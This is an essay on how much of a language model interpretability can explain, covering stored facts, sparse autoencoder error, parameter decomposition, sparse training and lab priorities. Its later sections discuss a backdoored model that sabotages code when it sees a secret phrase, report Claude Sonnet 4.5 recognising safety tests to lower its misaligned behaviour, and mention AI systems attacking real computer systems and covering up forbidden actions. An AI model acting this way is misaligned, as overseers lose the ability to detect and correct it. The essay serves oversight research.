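Researchers can already look up individual entries by questioning a model about any subject they name, but a complete list is much harder to get. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token names, and Pythia's subnetwork gives a sport for every one, including people who don't exist. Researchers could check a list by replacing the layers with it and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, but this wouldn't reveal which entries were missing. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in their blog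 post *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that reading the entries directly from a pretrained model's weights remains an open problem.

The storage scheme is partly understood, but only in small networks that memorise random facts. Researchers can write down several schemes that work, but they haven't yet shown that training produces any of them. A scheme that matched what a trained network does would be valuable, even though it wouldn't explain any individual entry. Researchers could then fully describe a memorising layer with the list of facts and a page of code, and be confident that the layer contained nothing else. In a layer that was part table and part algorithm, they might be able to subtract the table and study the rest.

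The meaning of the output is the easiest of the three to work out. A linear classifier can recover an athlete's sport from Pythia's activations after layer 6, even if nobody knows how the layers found it. Google DeepMind's team therefore recommends treating the early layers much like the model's embedding table, where the outputs matter more than how they are produced. However, training a classifier requires labelled examples, so this method finds only the attributes that someone has thought to look for. Researchers would also still have to check the entries individually. If Pythia had stored the wrong sport for one of the 1,500 athletes, even a researcher who understood the "plays baseball" direction perfectly would have to check that athlete's name to find the mistake.

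## How much of a model interpretability could cover

Google DeepMind's researchers could read off which sport Pythia had looked up, but they could not explain how it did the lookup. That could count as explaining most of the lookup or hardly any of it, depending on how we measure coverage, the share of a model that an explanation accounts for.

### Four measures of coverage

Coverage by parameters is the fraction of the weights whose role an explanation describes. Coverage by loss is based on how well the model predicts text when the explanation replaces the part it describes:

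loss recovered = (L₀ − L_E) / (L₀ − L_M)

L_M is the original model's loss, L_E is the loss when the explanation replaces part of the model, and L₀ is the loss when that part is deleted. Coverage by behaviour is the share of a chosen set of tasks on which the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do. Safety researchers care most about a narrower set of behaviours, such as deceiving users or sabotaging code. Coverage of that set is the hardest to calculate because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things a model might do.

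These measures can diverge widely. Suppose a model has 100 million weights, of which 90 million store facts and 9.9 million carry out general skills. The last 100,000 make it insert a security flaw into any program it writes after reading a certain phrase. Three researchers each explain a different part perfectly.

| Part explained | Parameters | Loss recovered | Ordinary test tasks | Dangerous behaviour |
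|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 90% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| General skills | 9.9% | 75% | 60% | 0% |
| Secret phrase | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 0% | 100% |

Someone who combined the first two explanations could report covering 99.9% of the parameters and nearly all of the loss, yet still know nothing about the flaw.

### The error of sparse autoencoders

Most attempts at broad coverage since 2023 have used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into understandable features. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of that activity is never exact. Researchers can measure how much the error matters by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activity.

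Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting an autoencoder at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make the damage worse. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is difficult to convert the damage into computing power because the right scaling curve for a model is hard to find.

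The same error can look tiny when measured as a share of loss recovered. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, no model can get below 1.7, and the gap above 1.7 shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in computing power. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power would then have a gap of 0.3 / 0.7² = 0.61 and a loss of 2.31. If deleting the layer's activity raises the loss to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.31 recovers (12 − 2.31) / (12 − 2) = 97%. In another reply to Bushnaq, the user leogao called this way of scoring "really quite wonky" because almost any reconstruction looks good compared with a model that is missing a layer.

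In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the error as still significant, with "no signs of going away". A footnote adds that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error isn't just noise from superposition. Rarely used lookup-table entries, such as those for individual people, would produce this pattern if they made up much of the error, but so would rarely used narrow rules.

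### Splitting up the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity but not how the weights produce it, whereas parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Braun and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and looked for simpler vectors that add up to it. Each simpler vector, or component, should carry out one of the network's mechanisms. Their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical, but still only for small models.

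Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products, called subcomponents, and train these to meet four conditions:

1. Together with a remainder term, the subcomponents add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
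3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each one is as simple as possible.

The third condition is difficult to test because there are so many combinations of subcomponents to remove. Suppose 100 subcomponents seem unnecessary for some input, but 50 of them each raise the score of the right answer by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, and removing a random half typically shifts the score by about 0.5, but removing only the 50 helpful ones lowers it by 5. The earlier method tested random removals, while the new one searches for the most damaging removals and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

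Bushnaq and colleagues used the resulting parts to trace how the model chooses between words such as "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand, which is a good sign that they understood at least that part of the model. In the attention layers, a single subcomponent often spanned several heads.

The first condition guarantees that the parts account for every parameter, so complete coverage of the parameters doesn't show how much anyone has understood. A better measure would be how many parts there are and how many of them people can explain.

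Decomposing a table of facts could produce an enormous list of subcomponents. According to the capacity formula of Giorlandino and colleagues and of Barnfield and colleagues, a square matrix 16,384 numbers wide can store about 8.4 million associations. If every association had its own subcomponent, each subcomponent would need two vectors of 16,384 numbers. Describing the matrix's 268 million weights would then take 275 billion numbers, about a thousand times as many. Related facts could share parts, and some vectors might be available from elsewhere in the model. But this would help little with birthdays, so decomposing a matrix full of them would mostly replace a compressed table with a much longer one.

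### Training models to be easier to explain

A different approach is to change how models learn. Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained transformers with most weights forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task. These results concern coverage by behaviour, and only for behaviours the researchers chose in advance.

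Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, directly measured coverage in terms of parameters. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify where the weight matters. In a model trained on children's stories, for instance, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

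They scored each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which undoes 80% of the increase. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, which undoes 10%. The score is the lower of the first fraction and one minus the second, so here it is the lower of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.8. A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. To count as robust, it also had to pass reliably on average across ten fresh samples of text.

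| Model | Non-zero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 0.4% |

About 99% of the weights in the Python model are zero, and a zero weight needs no explanation. If the MLP sample is typical of the whole model, coverage is 15% of the nonzero weights. Counting the zero weights as explained raises coverage to 99.15% of all weights (99% + 0.15%).

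If each weight in an ordinary model helps to store many unrelated facts, no short description could cover them all, which would explain the very low figures for these models. But the figures could also be low because few weights in these models had a large effect by themselves, and small effects are hard to describe reliably. The descriptions also cover only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

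Sparse training doesn't remove the need to store facts. A million birthdays take the same 15 million bits in any model, so a sparse one would need enough non-zero weights, in the right positions, to specify them all. Cost is also an obstacle, and Google DeepMind saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for the largest systems. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps to convert between the two, which might let researchers use the sparse model to understand the ordinary one.

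### Labels for every neuron

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks ordinary networks are much easier to read than this suggests. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reported a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He argues that many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs only because they started with one job and expanded from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

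The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentages as rough. His results are compatible with those for single weights, because a neuron has thousands of weights and may have a clear role even if none of them does.

Even a perfect label for every neuron would fall far short of an inventory of the model's facts. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million MLP neurons. At 2 bits per parameter and 50 bits per fact, it has room for 16.2 billion facts, or about 2,400 per neuron. If it used only a tenth of its capacity for facts, there would still be about 240 per neuron. Cammarata mentions a *Titanic* neuron that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. A researcher can learn from the label "Titanic" when the neuron is active, but not which details about the ship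 it helps the model recall, or whether they are correct.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post responding to Goodfire, reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. By this measure, the remaining 8% seem to account for nearly all of the model's performance. testingthewaters welcomes the work but points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so it may reveal little about those situations.

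### Guarantees and their length

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it can support a proof of how well the model performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. For four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs and gives the exact accuracy.

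An explanation of the mechanism can shorten the proof by covering many inputs at once. But where the explanation is approximate, the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the leftover errors favor the wrong answer. Shorter proofs therefore tended to guarantee less. Explanations that matched the model more closely gave better guarantees, but small errors without a pattern added up and were a major obstacle.

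A proof that a model knows a million unrelated birthdays has to check each date separately, and a proof that covers only half of them can't guarantee more than 50% accuracy. But for a general adder, one argument about carrying could cover 10^20 sums. The proofs by Gross and colleagues covered only tiny models with a single simple task, so nobody knows what guarantee, if any, this approach could give for a large language model.

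### A model with 70 billion parameters

We can estimate the length of a full explanation of a realistic model from the number of facts it could store. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store 140 billion bits, enough for 2.8 billion facts at 50 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li needed roughly 50 bits for all six details of an invented person, so the number of separate facts could be several times higher. For the table, we assume that the weights used for storage are full and that a person takes one minute to check each entry, working 2,000 hours a year.

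| | 90% of weights are storage | 10% of weights are storage |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries | 2.5 billion | 280 million |
| Work to check them | 21,000 person-years | 2,300 person-years |
| Weights left to explain | 7 billion | 63 billion |
| Compared with the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed | 104 times as large | 940 times as large |

Even the smaller list is far too long for people to read, so whether a model is 10% or 90% storage does not determine whether anyone could list everything stored in it. This percentage matters much more for the rest of the model.

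If Karpathy is right and most of the weights are storage around a small core, an explanation of the model would have two parts: a list too long to finish and an account of the core that researchers might one day complete. They could study the core's 7 billion weights without completing the list first. Those weights could hold up to 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes, so a small core isn't necessarily simple. It would be simple only if it consisted of procedures as compact as modular addition on a circle.

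If abilities lie on a continuum, much of the capacity may be in narrow rules. If half of it held single facts and the other half held rules of 500 bits each, the model would have 1.4 billion facts and 140 million rules. A rule is more useful to know than a fact because it covers many inputs, but harder to check. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic rules produce an answer only in combination, so a researcher would have to know what each rule does and how the rules interact. There would be about 10^16 pairs of rules, though most would presumably never be active together.

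If the same weights store facts and carry out skills, researchers can't set aside any part of the model. Suppose facts make up 90% of the information but are spread over all 70 billion weights. Researchers might explain every general skill they knew of and still find a large unexplained remainder in each matrix. That remainder might be only facts, or it might include a skill nobody had noticed. The only sure way to tell would be to subtract the facts, which requires a complete list of them. The one-way dependence that Du and colleagues found makes this somewhat less discouraging. If facts rely on the machinery for skills more than skills rely on facts, researchers can at least explain the skills first.

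### The case for leaving storage unexplained

Google DeepMind's team argued in its *Fact Finding* posts that interpretability can be useful without explaining how models look up facts, as long as researchers can read the results. The team expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and later layers, after the early layers have identified the people and things in the text. The early layers also make little use of the text before a name, so they are less likely to be doing anything beyond this identification.

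Newer tools make a lookup's output easier to read because, unlike classifiers, they don't need labelled examples. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which tokens an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce, so it can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity at each layer into clusters and discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

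The team went further in its pragmatic vision, saying that near-complete reverse-engineering is "not needed" to make advanced AI go well. It described networks as having some readable structure, which includes the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It was willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects.

Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't know how the model recognised tests or which stored examples of tests it drew on. This is good evidence that a partial explanation can answer an important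 question. However, the researchers knew which direction to look for because they already suspected what was wrong.

### A harmful entry that nobody checks

The main objection is that a rare harmful behaviour could be one of the billions of entries in the lookup table. A secret phrase that makes a model sabotage code is a stored association, like the one between a person's name and their birthday. Suppose the phrase appears once in a billion tokens, and an explanation that omits it adds 20 to the loss each time. The average loss then rises by 0.00000002, which is too small to detect by measuring loss recovered.

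One reply is that the entry only triggers the harmful behaviour. To sabotage a program, a model has to understand the code and write a flaw that works, and it would presumably do this with general circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues that found harmful output depends on a compact set of weights that researchers can prune. If so, it might be enough to understand and watch that set. But this wouldn't catch harmful information that the model has stored. A model that has memorised the wrong dose of a medicine can hurt someone by recalling it, even if there is no bad intention in its circuits.

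Another reply is that researchers need to notice an entry only when the model uses it. A conversation draws on a tiny fraction of what a model has stored, so monitoring the model's activity is far less work than reading the whole table. A summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as other safety methods catch the rest.

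How safe that would be depends on which concepts the tools miss. If they miss each concept at random a tenth of the time, a plan that uses one concept at ten separate moments has a one in ten billion chance of going undetected. If they always miss the same tenth of concepts, a plan that relies on one of those concepts always goes undetected. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missed every time, since larger autoencoders keep finding new ones in the reconstruction error of smaller autoencoders.

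AI models could also do the checking. If listing and checking an entry took 200 tokens, an inventory of 2.5 billion entries would take about 500 billion tokens. That is roughly 3% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train one 8-billion-parameter model, so the length of the list is no longer a decisive obstacle. Describing individual weights would be more work. A 70-billion-parameter model has 28 weights for every entry in the table's larger estimate, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method generates 100 candidate descriptions for each weight.

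Knowing what to ask is the harder problem. One AI model can question another about every person in Wikipedia or the doses of medicines, and correct the mistakes it finds. It can't try every possible secret phrase, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^51 phrases of ten tokens. Researchers would have to find such a phrase by reading the entries from the weights, which Garcia and colleagues call an open problem. An inventory made by questioning would therefore cover ordinary facts more completely than the entries that worry people most.

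### What the laboratories now aim for

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything in a model. Google DeepMind's team says it gave up on complete reverse-engineering partly because progress had been disappointing. It now judges its work by whether the work helps with specific problems, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and it wants some researchers to continue.

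Critics worry that this changes what counts as success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores on practical tasks end up prioritizing the scores. It warns in particular about tools that describe a model's activity in words, because the descriptions can include thoughts the model never had.

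Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

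Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are good reasons to work on monitoring first, but they aren't evidence that the unexplained entries are harmless. Cammarata, who wants to use large numbers of AI agents to study neurons and circuits directly, thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks is much better than he had feared.
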